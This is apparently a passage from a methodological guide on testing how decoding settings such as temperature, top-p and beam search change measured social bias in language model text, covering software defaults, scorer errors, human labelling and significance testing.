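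Both studies varied one parameter at a time. Deployed systems usually combine temperature with truncation, and their combined effect can't be inferred from the effect of each alone. For example, a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, so top-p reaches its threshold after fewer tokens and excludes more of them.

The remedy is to cross the parameters. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) did this in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, which re-examined the evidence for min-p. They tested 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 on school mathematics problems, combining each with six values of k, six of p and six of min-p's threshold. This run and a second one with different prompt formatting took about 6,000 hours in total on A100 graphics processors.

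A small grid can be enough for a bias study. Four temperatures (0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.3), each run without truncation and then with three values of top-k, three of top-p and three of min-p, make 40 settings. One of these, temperature 1 without truncation, is reference sampling. With 60 prompts and 100 continuations per prompt at each setting, the grid produces 240,000 short texts. Greedy decoding and each beam width add one text per prompt. The right number of continuations depends on how small a change the study needs to detect.

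In this grid, each truncation method gets twelve settings. Equal numbers matter when a study compares each algorithm's best result, because an algorithm tried at more settings is more likely to get a good score by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in one of the original min-p evaluations, min-p was tried at about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain temperature sampling. In their own comparison, they drew the same number of settings at random for each algorithm, recorded each algorithm's best score, repeated the draw 150 times and averaged the results. Min-p's advantage largely disappeared, although with one prompt format it still scored higher on two of twelve models. The same procedure works for bias, with the smallest gap in place of the best score.

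### Comparing algorithms at equal variety

Even a full grid leaves a question about causes. If top-p has a smaller gap than top-k, this may be due to the way it selects tokens, or only to the amount of variety it lets through. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, dealt with the same problem for text quality by comparing algorithms at equal entropy:

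entropy of a setting = average of −log Q(text) over texts drawn with that setting.

Q(text) is the product of the token probabilities after temperature and truncation. Greedy decoding has an entropy of zero because it gives each prompt only one possible text, with probability 1. For other settings, entropy is easy to estimate if the software reports the adjusted token probabilities. The negative logs of a text's token probabilities sum to −log Q(text), and the average of these sums over the sampled texts estimates the entropy.

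Zhang and colleagues tested five settings per algorithm on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. They generated continuations of exactly 30 tokens for 48 prompts and collected over 38,000 paired ratings from crowdworkers. At high entropy, temperature, top-k and top-p produced text of similar quality. At low entropy, top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. The result of a comparison at a single entropy level would therefore depend on the level chosen, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fair test has to cover a range.

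For bias, the comparison plots the gap against entropy, with one curve per algorithm. If the curves coincide, the gap depends only on the amount of variety, whereas if they separate, the choice of algorithm also affects it. Beam search and greedy decoding both have zero entropy, so their results need separate reporting.

Entropy suits this purpose better than the diversity score of Garces Arias and colleagues, which measures repetition within a text. A setting that returned the same varied paragraph every time would have high diversity and zero entropy. If a hosted model's probabilities are unavailable, diversity is a usable substitute, especially if the researcher computes it across all the continuations of a prompt. Interpolating in the table above gives top-k at 50 about the same diversity as top-p at 0.86 or a temperature of 0.82. These equivalents are averages over seven models, so researchers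 should measure their own for a new study.

Some researchers may prefer to match settings on quality, so that a setting doesn't rank well just because it produces gibberish. A single quality score is a poor basis for this because it can hide large differences. *Decoding Decoded* combines diversity, coherence and similarity to human text into one number. Top-p at 0.95 scores 85.3 on it and adaptive contrastive search, a method that penalises repetition, scores 85.7, but their scores for similarity to human text are 90.1 and 79.6. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) propose ranking one strategy above another only when the ranking holds however the measures are weighted. This leaves many pairs unranked, which is more accurate than calling them tied.

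Matching isn't always appropriate. A company that wants to know what will happen if it switches to another setting needs the unmatched comparison, because its users will also experience the change in variety.

### Settings that the software adds

Setting the temperature to 1 doesn't guarantee reference sampling. In Transformers, the most common library for running open models, k defaults to 50 unless the user or the model's settings file sets another value, according to Hugging Face's *Generation* documentation. A researcher who sets only the temperature therefore gets top-k sampling. In the diversity table, the difference between k = 50 and no truncation is 13 points. Akyürek and colleagues used the library's defaults for everything they didn't vary. If their version also defaulted to k = 50, their results at T = 1 come from a truncated distribution.

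The settings file that developers often publish with a model, generation_config.json, is a second source of hidden values. vLLM, a program for running models at high speed, applies the file by default. According to vLLM's *Generative Models*, users can turn this off by passing generation_config="vllm". The values can be extreme. One *generation config* on Hugging Face's site has k = 2, p = 0.6 and T = 0.8. In a temperature sweep that left k at 2, the model would choose from at most two tokens at each step, however high the temperature. Hosted services may use the same files. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025) gives T = 0.6 and p = 0.9 as the defaults for Llama 3.3 70B.

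Other programs have their own defaults. For llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on personal computers, Debian's *llama-server* manual page lists T = 0.8, k = 40, p = 0.95 and a min-p threshold of 0.05, all active at once. Two programs left at their defaults can therefore decode the same model differently. Researchers should set every parameter explicitly, including those they want to switch off. They can then check the settings by recording the rank of each sampled token. Under true reference sampling, some tokens in a large sample will rank below 50th.

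Programs also differ in the order in which they apply temperature and truncation. By default, llama.cpp truncates first and applies temperature last. A similar program, mistral.rs, applies temperature first, according to its *Sampling parameters* page. The order doesn't affect top-k, because temperature doesn't change which tokens are the most probable, but it can matter a great deal for top-p and min-p. The table shows the effect of the order for top-p at 0.75, using the first prompt of the toy example, where the negative continuation has probability 0.30 for group A and 0.20 for group B.

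| Temperature | Temperature first: A | B | Gap | Truncation first: A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.155 |
| T = 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

At T = 2, the same temperature and top-p values give a gap of 6 points when temperature is applied first and 40 when truncation is applied first. Applying temperature first flattens both distributions enough for top-p to keep the negative continuation for both groups. Truncating first removes that continuation for group B, and no temperature can restore it. The order has also varied in published work. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Nguyen and colleagues applied temperature after truncation in their first human study of min-p and before truncation in their second.

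Researchers may be unable to change the decoding settings of hosted models. Aboulalaâ reports that several leading models accept only default sampling parameters, so nobody outside the companies that run them can compare decoding methods on those models. Outsiders can measure the bias of the product as a whole, but can't tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the decoder.

Programs treat temperature 0 as a request for greedy decoding because they cannot divide by zero. vLLM does this for any temperature below 0.00001. Greedy decoding should give one fixed text per prompt, yet outputs can vary between programs, and sometimes between runs. In the forum thread *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results*, a user reports different greedy outputs from Transformers and vLLM with the same small Qwen model, despite using 32-bit precision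 and deterministic options. Computers round intermediate results, and the rounding can depend on the software and on how many prompts the machine processes together. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may differ. A greedy result should therefore come from more than one run, ideally with different batch sizes.

### Length and the selection of samples

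Longer continuations give the model more chances to produce an insult, and length can affect groups unequally. In Akyürek and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, texts about Sikhism had 18 times the average toxicity of texts about Hinduism when the continuations were 10 tokens long, but only 3.8 times at 40 tokens. The ratio didn't fall steadily with length, and it rose again after 40 tokens.

The ratio of 18 is better evidence of an unstable measurement than of hostility to Sikhs. BOLD has only 639 prompts for seven belief systems, and the prompts differ between religions. Akyürek and colleagues also scored each prompt together with its continuation, so in a ten-token test much of the scored text was Wikipedia's wording. A near-zero average for Hinduism would also inflate the ratio.

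On the gender prompts, length also affected which prompt set had the larger female-to-male ratio. HONEST did at 10 tokens, but BOLD did at 50 tokens, with 1.43 against 1.23 for HONEST. In ten-token continuations of BOLD prompts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reversed the direction of the gap, from more toxic texts about women to more toxic texts about men. Greedy decoding, which produces one text per prompt, gave unusually high ratios. For beam search on HONEST prompts, the ratio ranged from 0.82 to 1.65 depending on the number of beams and the length. A researcher who tested only one combination of settings could therefore have reported a bias against women, a bias against men or almost none.

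The length limit should be the same for every group and setting, and should count only new tokens. Transformers still accepts an older limit, max_length, that includes the prompt, so a longer group name leaves fewer tokens for the continuation. The model can also end a text before reaching the limit, and decoding affects how often it does, so studies should report the average length for each group under each setting. If the lengths differ much, scoring only the first 20 or 30 tokens of every text is a useful check.

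The choice of which samples to score can also change the result. Akyürek and colleagues drew 20 continuations per prompt and compared groups by average toxicity, using only the most toxic continuation, then the two most toxic, and so on up to all 20. The ratio for Hispanic and Latino Americans relative to European Americans was 1.32 with only the most toxic continuation and 1.05 with the ten most toxic. For women and men, the ratio fell from 1.14 with the most toxic continuation to 1.03 with the five most toxic. The disparity was concentrated in the most toxic outputs, which matter for studying rare abuse but don't represent typical text. A decoding comparison has to use the same selection rule under every setting, so a study that includes greedy decoding, which produces one continuation per prompt, can't score only the worst of 20.

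### What to record

Akyürek and colleagues recommend publishing a table with a row for each combination of prompt set and decoding setting and a column for each scorer. A study needs to record the following so that others can reproduce the rows.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | exact name and version; base or chat model; any chat formatting or system prompt |
| Prompts | the complete list, with the group each one names and whether all groups share the same templates |
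| Software | program, version, numerical precision and batch size |
| Sampling | temperature, k, p, min-p threshold and repetition penalties, including those switched off; the order in which they apply |
| Beam search | number of beams, length penalty, stopping rule, and whether the search also samples |
| Length | maximum number of new tokens; average actual length by group and setting |
| Samples | continuations per prompt, random seeds, and which continuations the scorer received |
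| Variety and quality | entropy or diversity for each setting, and each quality measure separately |
| Hosted models | provider, dates of the requests, parameters sent, and any that the provider ignores or fixes |
| Grid | every setting tested, including those left out of the main results |
| Output | the generated texts themselves, so that others can score them again |

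## Scoring the text without mistaking bad writing for bias

Every scorer mislabels some texts. If its errors are equally common under every decoding setting, they make differences between settings harder to detect without creating them. But decoding changes the quality of the writing. Beam search and low temperatures tend to produce repetition, and high temperatures tend to produce gibberish. A scorer may mislabel both more often than fluent prose, and the extra errors would then look like more bias.

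### An error rate that differs between settings

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a toxicity scorer. Its sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that it labels toxic, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it labels toxic. Together with the true level, they determine the measured one:

measured level = sensitivity × true level + false positive rate × (1 − true level).

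Suppose that 10% of texts are toxic under two decoding settings and that the scorer catches 80% of them. The scorer also mislabels some harmless texts as toxic: 2% under the first setting, which produces fluent text, and 8% under the second, which produces degenerate text. The measured toxicity rates are 8% + 1.8% = 9.8% and 8% + 7.2% = 15.2%. The second setting appears about 55% more toxic than the first, although only the quality of the writing differs.

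If the extra false positives fall only on texts that name group A, they create a gap:

| Setting | True level, both groups | Measured, A | Measured, B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 10% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 0 |
| Degenerate | 10% | 15.2% | 9.8% | 5.4 points |

Errors that are the same for both groups do less damage. In that case

measured gap = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true gap.

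For the fluent text the factor is 0.78, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.8 but keeps its direction.

Differences in sensitivity can also reverse a result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a case in which a language model grades two versions of a system, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The new version truly passes 65% of its tasks, 2 points more than the old one. If the grader is 3 points less sensitive to the new version's outputs, the new version's measured pass rate is 0.25 points lower than the old one's. Collecting more texts reduces random noise but doesn't correct this error.

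### How each scorer reaches a label

VADER looks up each word in a list that gives it a positive or negative value, adjusts the values for neighbours such as "not" and "very", and adds them up. It then squeezes the sum S into the range from −1 to 1:

score = S / √(S² + 15).

Dhamala and colleagues counted a text as negative if it scored −0.25 or below. A mildly negative word with a value of −0.8 gives a score of −0.20 if it occurs once and −0.38 if it occurs twice. A repetition loop can therefore push a text over the threshold without adding any meaning. Gibberish makes a text less likely to cross the threshold, because strings that aren't on the word list count as zero.

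Sheng and colleagues built the regard classifier by further training BERT, a language model designed for analysing text, on sentences that people had labelled for regard. Such a classifier can learn any pattern that went with a label in its training data, including the name of a group, and it returns a label even for text unlike anything it was trained on. Checks against human judgement may leave that kind of text out. In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020), annotators judged how a text affects the way most people in society perceive the person in it, and could answer "does not make sense". The comparison with the classifier kept only texts that a majority had marked as negative, positive or without impact, so it provides little evidence of how the classifier handles gibberish.

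Toxicity classifiers also learn from labelled examples. Detoxify is an open program trained on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective. Perspective itself learned from online comments, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that text from a language model is outside Perspective's intended use.

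Perspective's scores are also harder to interpret than they look. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised them on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a collection, it means only a 50% chance where one text in ten is toxic, because harmless texts are then nine times as common as toxic ones. In that second collection, the usual threshold of 0.5 would mean a 10% chance.

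Length also affects the scores, because Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. A 20-token continuation fits within that limit, but one of 256 tokens runs to roughly a thousand characters in English. The rule-based labeller in Alam's *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) read only the first 250 characters of an answer, and it agreed with a human annotator 91% of the time within that window and 70% beyond it. If one decoding setting produces longer texts than another, a cut-off like this gives the two settings different error rates.

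Welbl and colleagues note that stopping generation after a fixed number of tokens can also cause scoring errors, because it can split a word and leave a fragment, such as "ass", that may trigger a toxicity classifier. They therefore generated longer samples for their human evaluation and removed incomplete sentences at the end. Perspective tended to agree more with human raters on longer texts. Split words are probably more common in high-temperature text, because it contains more rare words, which models build from several tokens.

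A judging model is a language model that labels a text according to written instructions. Researchers can tell it what to look for, such as whether the text demeans the person named in the prompt. In *Decoding Biases* (2024), a judging model matched human annotations of gender bias better than the other automatic measures tested. A judging model's labels can depend on how the instructions are worded, so a study needs to use the same instructions throughout and publish them.

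### Scorers that disagree about the same text

Akyürek and colleagues ran two toxicity scorers on the same GPT-3 texts, which continued BOLD prompts for ten tokens at temperature 1. Detoxify rated texts about women 83% more toxic than texts about men (a female-to-male ratio of 1.83), while Perspective rated them 15% less toxic (a ratio of 0.85).

Sampling can't explain the disagreement, since both programs scored identical texts. The disagreement also persisted in the other three combinations of temperature and length on BOLD, where Detoxify's ratios were 1.60 to 1.62 and Perspective's were 0.83 or 0.84. But on the HONEST templates, both programs rated texts about women as more toxic under every setting. The disagreement therefore depends on the text, and no fixed adjustment could convert one program's ratios into the other's. The Wikipedia openings in BOLD seldom lead to abuse, so average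 scores there are probably low. A few texts that only one program rates highly could then account for much of the difference. Akyürek and colleagues left the human evaluation column in their results blank, so their study can't show which program was more accurate.

On BOLD, as on HONEST, the apparent effect of decoding depended on the scorer. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 for the ten-token texts reduced Detoxify's ratio to 1.60 but left Perspective's almost unchanged at 0.84.

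Akyürek and colleagues report a similar conflict for sentiment, with a ratio of 1.25 from VADER and 0.98 from a second program. This comparison deserves less weight because the second program is a version of the language model DistilBERT trained on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and may not measure sentiment at all.

Akyürek and colleagues give more examples of toxic text that isn't aimed at the group in the prompt. Detoxify gave 0.98 to a GPT-2 text in which a bride is raped, and 0.99 to one that uses a swearword to call some uncles lucky. Decoding could change how common such texts are, because a continuation that drifts from the prompt is more likely to insult other people instead. Human annotators or a judging model should therefore assess separately whether the text is toxic and whether the toxicity is aimed at the group in the prompt.

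### Repetition, typos and broken output

Dhamala and colleagues ran two tests of whether poor writing distorts their automatic scores. In the first, annotators labeled the regard and sentiment of 164 texts that people had rated as low in quality. The rank correlation between human and automatic labels was 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment. However, a correlation can stay high even when a scorer labels too many texts negative. Without the same figures for fluent text, we also can't tell whether the poor writing made the scorers worse.

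In the second test, Dhamala and colleagues damaged the 1,489 sentences with the highest quality ratings by swapping words at random.

| Words swapped | Negative regard | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.89% | 15.84% |
| 10% | 23.70% | 15.81% |
| 30% | 22.63% | 15.48% |
| 50% | 21.72% | 15.43% |

They conclude that the scores fluctuate only slightly. But shuffling changes only the order of the words, whereas real degeneration changes the words themselves. Dhamala and colleagues gave their quality raters one example that reads "the person was known for dance, murder, dance, murder, dance" and another made up of fragments such as "upperSDA" and "ayayaya". Shuffling can't add repeated words or nonsense strings like these. VADER would pass the shuffling test almost regardless of its weaknesses, because it mostly adds up word values, and a sum doesn't depend on order.

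Large effects are still hard to attribute to scoring errors alone. In the same study, negative regard for women rose by 12.5 points at the higher temperature. If the true level had stayed constant, the false positive rate would have had to rise by about 15 points. That is unlikely because most GPT-2 text is still readable at temperatures of 0.9 and below. Scoring errors alone could more easily explain a gap of two or three points.

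Typos are a more realistic kind of damage than shuffling. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype about one of two people. They asked four judging models which person, if either, each response favoured, then asked again after adding typos to about a quarter of the words.

| Judging model | Neutral became biased | Biased became neutral |
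|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had labelled about 2,110 of the original responses neutral, so the typos led it to relabel 11% of them as biased, which exceeds the 6-point rise in false positives in the worked example. For GPT-5.4 the share was 1.6%, and the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in the whole text to label it neutral, but can label it biased from a single surviving fragment.

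With several kinds of noise combined, the four judges together also produced far more false alarms about religion (102) and disability (101) than about gender (39). These numbers don't transfer directly to decoding, because typos differ from repetition loops. Ryu and colleagues also didn't check whether the person the judge picked was the one the stereotype targets. But the results show that the choice of judge can matter more than the kind of noise, and that a small open model is a risky scorer for high-temperature text.

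Broken text can also make a model look fairer. Alam asked Llama-3.1-8B a set of 80 questions, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counted an answer as unfair if it chose a group. When Alam switched off ten attention heads that earlier work had linked to bias, 25 of the 80 answers became unclassifiable. Of the other 55, 58% were unfair, down from 71% before the change. Alam attributes the drop to broken text and excludes any condition in which more than 20% of answers are unclassifiable.

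Leaving out the broken answers did not solve the problem, because the remaining 55 may not be typical. About 32 of the 80 answers were definitely unfair, so the unfair share ranges from a lower limit of 40%, if none of the broken answers would have been unfair, to an upper limit of 71%, if all of them would have been. The upper limit equals the share before the change, so the data are compatible with no improvement. A decoding study should likewise give scorers and annotators an "unreadable" label, report how often it is used for each group and setting, and calculate both limits.

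### Errors that depend on the group

Scorers can also treat groups differently when the writing is good. Demchak, Guan and colleagues changed the group words in sentences about stereotypes and found that classifiers of the kind used with BOLD scored the versions differently (*Assessing Bias in Metric Models for LLM Open-Ended Generation Bias Benchmarks*). Language models used as judges have the same problem. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated how readily such models label a comment hateful depending on the group it targets. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and group, the estimate differed significantly from what the model's overall strictness would predict.

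A researcher can run a similar test on the study's own texts by replacing one group's name with another's and scoring the texts again. Any change in score must come from the scorer's sensitivity to the name. Repeating the test for each decoding setting would show whether degenerate text increases that sensitivity. The test only works where the swap leaves the meaning intact, and it misses scorer bias triggered by dialect or subject matter.

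Welbl and colleagues found such a bias with tweets as prompts. They generated 25 continuations of each tweet with their own language model and scored them with Perspective. Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 72% of tweets in African-American English and 59% of tweets in a variety associated with white Americans. Human annotators gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10, respectively. These averages come from 100 texts per dialect and have standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02, so they don't rule out a real gap of several hundredths. They also measure average toxicity, while the automatic figures depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations. Still, the human scores don't support a gap as large as the one in the automatic scores.

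Their study also compared ways of making a model less toxic. After the strongest interventions, annotators disagreed with Perspective about most of the texts it had scored above 0.75. Among the texts from one heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". The false positive rate may depend on how a text was generated, but part of the effect is arithmetic. With a sensitivity of 80% and a constant false positive rate of 2%, false positives make up 18% of the flagged texts when one text in ten is toxic, and 71% when one in a hundred is. A decoding setting that reduces toxicity will therefore leave a higher proportion of false positives among the texts that still score as toxic.

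### Scores that change over time

A scorer on a company's server can change during a study. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* compared the scores published with RealToxicityPrompts in 2020 with new Perspective scores for the same prompts in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring old outputs in HELM, a public benchmark of language models, moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd place out of 37.

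If a researcher scores greedy outputs one year and top-p outputs the next, an update to the scorer between the two will look like an effect of decoding. The study should therefore score all texts together and record the date. Results copied from earlier papers have the same problem.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to score new text with it or check old scores. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a replacement's scores with Perspective's. Close agreement would not prove the replacement accurate, since it might share Perspective's errors.

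For new studies they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose exact version a researcher can keep. Detoxify is one such classifier, but its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Hosted judging models bring back the original problem if the company can replace the model without changing its name.

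### Human labels from every setting and group

Measuring how a scorer's errors vary requires human labels for text from every combination of decoding setting and group. A sample from the fluent setting alone would miss the problem in the worked example.

Che and colleagues set a good example for checking automatic labels in their study of how samplers affect the gender of characters. They used a judging model to label the gender of each story's main character. To check it, two authors independently labelled 300 stories without knowing which model and sampler had produced each story or how the judging model had labelled it. Of these, 200 came in equal numbers from eight combinations of model and sampler, and the other 100 were cases where the judging model and a simple pronoun count had disagreed. The two authors agreed on 94% of the stories, with a kappa of 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and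 1 is perfect agreement). A third author settled the remaining 18.

The judging model was right on 98.5% of the 200 stories and the pronoun count on 91%. On the 100 disputed stories, the judging model was right 72% of the time and the pronoun count 23%. Of the judging model's 28 mistakes on the disputed stories, 22 were failures to name a gender and only one named the opposite gender, so its mistakes mostly removed stories from the count.

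Che and colleagues recalculated their main effect with different labels. For LLaDA, it was 0.28 with the judging model, 0.21 with a second model and 0.15 with the pronoun count, where 0 means no effect. The 95% interval for the pronoun-count estimate included 0. The pronoun count also picks up secondary characters, which probably weakens the measured effect.

This design is weak at detecting errors that vary because it includes only 25 stories per combination, and even a perfect score on 25 is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. Regard and toxicity need more annotators than gender does, because people agree less about them. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each text for toxicity and measured an agreement of 0.49 on a scale similar to kappa.

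With enough labels, a researcher can reverse the formula for the measured level, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for judging models:

corrected level = (measured level − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

In the worked example this recovers 10% for both settings, but only if each setting has its own error rates. Pooling the labels would give an average false positive rate of 5%, and the correction would then make matters worse:

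| Setting | Measured | Corrected with its own rates | Corrected with pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 9.8% | 10% | 6.4% |
| Degenerate | 15.2% | 10% | 13.6% |

The false difference grows from 5.4 points to 7.2. The same happens to a gap if the researcher pools groups whose error rates differ.

Estimating error rates separately for each group and decoding setting requires many labels. If a researcher labels 200 texts for one group under the degenerate setting, about 180 will be harmless, and the estimated false positive rate will typically be off by 2 points, which shifts the corrected level by about 2.5 points. Welbl and colleagues made better use of their annotators by oversampling high-scoring texts and weighting the results to compensate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) advises reporting both kinds of error with intervals that treat answers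 to the same question as related. In a bias test, this means grouping continuations by prompt.

The correction becomes unreliable when a scorer does little better than chance, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a biology test in which a judging model was almost uninformative about one of two models, and several correction methods ranked the two in the wrong order with high confidence. If a scorer performs that badly on degenerate text, the researcher should drop its labels for that setting and compare the human labels directly.

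## Telling a decoder effect from sampling noise

If a model writes two sets of 1,000 texts under the same decoding setting, the measured gap between two groups will differ slightly between the sets. To show a decoder effect, the difference between two settings has to be larger than this variation. Most papers on generated text don't test for this. Garces Arias and colleagues reviewed text-generation research for their 2025 work on multicriteria evaluation and found that the share of papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024.

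### Testing the change in gap

Saying that decoding changes bias between groups means that the gap between the groups changes with the decoder. The hypothesis to test is that this change is zero.

An effect of decoding is a change in the gap between settings, so the test should be of that change. A common shortcut is to test each gap separately and report an effect if only one is significant. Suppose the gap is 8 points under top-p and 5 points under top-k, each with a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 3.5 points. The top-p gap is 2.29 standard errors from zero, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true gap were zero) of 0.02. The top-k gap is 1.43 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.15, so only the top-p gap is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But the change in gap is 3 points, with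 a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 4.95, if the two estimates are independent. Its p-value is 0.54, so the data give almost no reason to think that the settings differ.

Two results can have very different p-values without differing significantly from each other. In the blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Andrew Gelman compares p = 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with p = 0.2, which most would ignore. The two results lie 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, so they differ by 1.53, and the standard error of that difference is √2, or about 1.41.

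*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 language models refuse requests that would shift power between people. Models refused more often to help weaken another party when that party was larger, with an odds ratio of 1.68 for each step from an individual to a group to a society. When the user would gain power without anyone else losing it, the odds ratio was similar, at 1.62, but not significant. Separate tests would suggest that size matters for the first kind of request and not for the second. Martorell and colleagues also compared the two effects directly. The first odds ratio was 1.08 times the second, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 2.18, so they report no detectable difference.

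The shortcut of comparing p-values from separate tests is widespread in other sciences. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles and found that 111 of them tested an effect separately in females and males and interpreted the differing p-values as a sex difference. Separate tests can also hide a change. *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* gives an example in which the gap between groups is not significant on either occasion (p = 0.908 and p = 0.174), although the plotted data suggest that it changed.

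The researcher also has to choose in advance whether to compare groups by percentage-point gaps or by ratios, because the two can move in opposite directions, as they did in the toy example. Martorell and colleagues mostly used odds ratios, because these stay comparable when refusal rates differ greatly, and they repeated one of their main tests on both scales. Percentage points suit a study of how much more demeaning text readers from one group see than readers from another.

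### Distances above zero without any bias

Sampling noise raises a signed gap as often as it lowers it, but it makes distances too large on average because they can't be negative. The size of this error depends on how much the scores vary, which changes with the decoding algorithm.

Suppose a sentiment scorer gives 60% of texts a score of 0, 20% a score of +0.4 and 20% a score of −0.4, whichever group they describe. The true distance between the groups is zero. If a researcher draws one text per group, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the absolute difference between the two scores. There is a 48% chance that exactly one text scores 0, which gives a distance of 0.4, and an 8% chance that the two texts have opposite nonzero scores, which gives 0.8. The expected distance is

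0.48 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.256.

A less varied decoder might give 75% of texts a score of 0 and 12.5% each of the other two scores. Its expected distance is 0.175, so it looks about a third less biased, although neither decoder is biased.

| Texts per group | Expected distance, more varied decoder | Expected distance, less varied decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.175 |
| 100 | about 0.036 | about 0.030 |
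| 10,000 | about 0.0036 | about 0.0030 |

Dividing the error by ten takes 100 times as many texts. Unequal sample sizes also create a false difference between decoders. For the more varied decoder, the expected distance is 0.072 with 25 texts per group, twice the value with 100. The same caution applies to the distance scores that Sheng and colleagues report for several decoding algorithms.

Metrics that summarize differences across many groups have this problem too. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the difference between the highest and lowest group and the average deviation from the mean, and found that all six came out too high. They didn't examine the mean pairwise gap that Dhamala and colleagues use, but the same argument applies because it averages absolute differences.

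Shuffling the group labels shows how large a distance chance alone would produce. For each prompt, the researcher pools the texts about both groups, randomly splits them into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the distance. The average distance over 1,000 shuffles is the floor, the distance to expect without bias. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the observed one. Each decoding setting needs its own floor because texts vary more under some settings than others.

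Subtracting the floor removes the error when there is no bias, but it overcorrects when there is. Suppose the true gap is 10 points with a standard error of 3. The estimate will almost never be negative, so taking its absolute value adds almost no error. Subtracting the floor of 2.4 points would still reduce the gap to 7.6. A study should therefore report the floor beside the distance and treat the subtracted value as approximate.

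An exact correction exists for the variance between groups:

corrected variance = observed variance of the group levels − average squared standard error of those levels.

With two independent groups, this means subtracting the squared standard error of the gap from the squared gap. An observed gap of 5 points with a standard error of 4 gives 25 − 16 = 9, and the square root is a corrected gap of 3 points. If the result of the subtraction is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

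They also show that an ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, fails for this quantity. They simulated 100 groups of 50 observations each, all with a true level of 80%. The 95% bootstrap intervals should have included the true variance of zero about 95% of the time, but never did, even after the correction. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data, and the correction removes only one of the two. Intervals from a version that subtracts both included zero in 99.7% of simulations. When the groups' true levels differed, this version raised coverage from 67.6% to 94.9%.

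Any of these methods can be checked on a comparison where no effect is possible. Martorell and colleagues counted, for each model, how many requests it refused only with the nationalities in one arrangement (b) and how many only with them swapped (c), then computed |b − c| / (b + c). With four such requests and no bias, this averages 0.375 rather than zero, so they subtracted the value expected by chance. Swapping the American and Chinese sides gave 0.14 above chance for requests that shift power. Swapping two neutral countries gave −0.004, close to the zero expected without bias. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares two independent samples of the same model for the same purpose. The equivalent in a decoding study is to run reference sampling twice with different random seeds, since any difference between the two runs is noise.

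### Variation within and between prompts

Continuations of one prompt resemble each other. "The woman was known for" may lead to negative text half the time and "The woman worked as" only a tenth of the time, so another continuation of the first prompt says little about the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions and divides the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. For a bias test with P prompts and K continuations per prompt,

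variance of a level = B / P + W / (P × K),

where B is the variance of the true level between prompts and W is the average variance of the labels within a prompt. More continuations reduce only the second term. The within-prompt correlation ρ is B / (B + W), and it determines how many independent texts the sample is worth:

effective number of texts = P × K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ).

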